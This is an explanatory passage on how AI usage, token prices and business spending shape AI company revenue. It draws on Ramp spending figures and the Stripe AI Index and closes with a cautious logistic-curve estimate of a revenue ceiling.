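AI usage can grow much faster than the number of users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's token volume grew 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the number of ChatGPT users grew 2.5- to 3-fold over the same period, so volume per user may have grown as much as 20-fold. A growth curve fitted to user numbers would have missed most of the demand for computing power.

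AI spending also grew faster than adoption among businesses on Ramp. Between July and October 2026, the share of businesses paying for AI rose by less than a percentage point. Monthly AI spending per employee rose from $12 to $16.32 at the median firm, and from $7,401 to about $10,200 among the top 1% of spenders. If Ramp defined these groups the same way both times, spending in each group grew by more than a third in three months.

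Revenue also depends on price:

revenue = users × use per user × price per unit of use.

Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month. After that drop, customers would have to buy 27% more tokens to keep their spending constant. Their token spending rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic in October 2026, so revenue looked nearly flat while use was growing fast.

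Todd reported that leading AI companies' revenue was growing eightfold a year in early 2026, which is about 19% a month. The October figures are far below that rate, but they don't show that the companies' total revenue has slowed as much. Ramp's data leave out consumers and foreign customers. Also, 1% of the businesses account for 80% of the spending on the two companies, so a few large customers can raise or lower total spending in the data.

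The payments company Stripe has a broader index of nearly 20,000 AI businesses, with each business's weight capped at 5%. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) reports that their revenue grew by 103% in the year to 8 November 2026. Over the last 13 weeks of that period, revenue grew at an annualized rate of about 80%, down from 140% a few months earlier. The median business's revenue grew by 41% over the year.

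A forecaster could use that slowdown to estimate a ceiling. If revenue rose by 25% to 40% between those two growth readings, a logistic curve fitted to them would level off about 40% to 60% above current revenue. At the latest growth rate, revenue would pass that ceiling within ten months. The estimate relies on only two growth rates, and the earlier one may change because Tedeschi recalculates the seasonal adjustment for the whole series as new data arrive.
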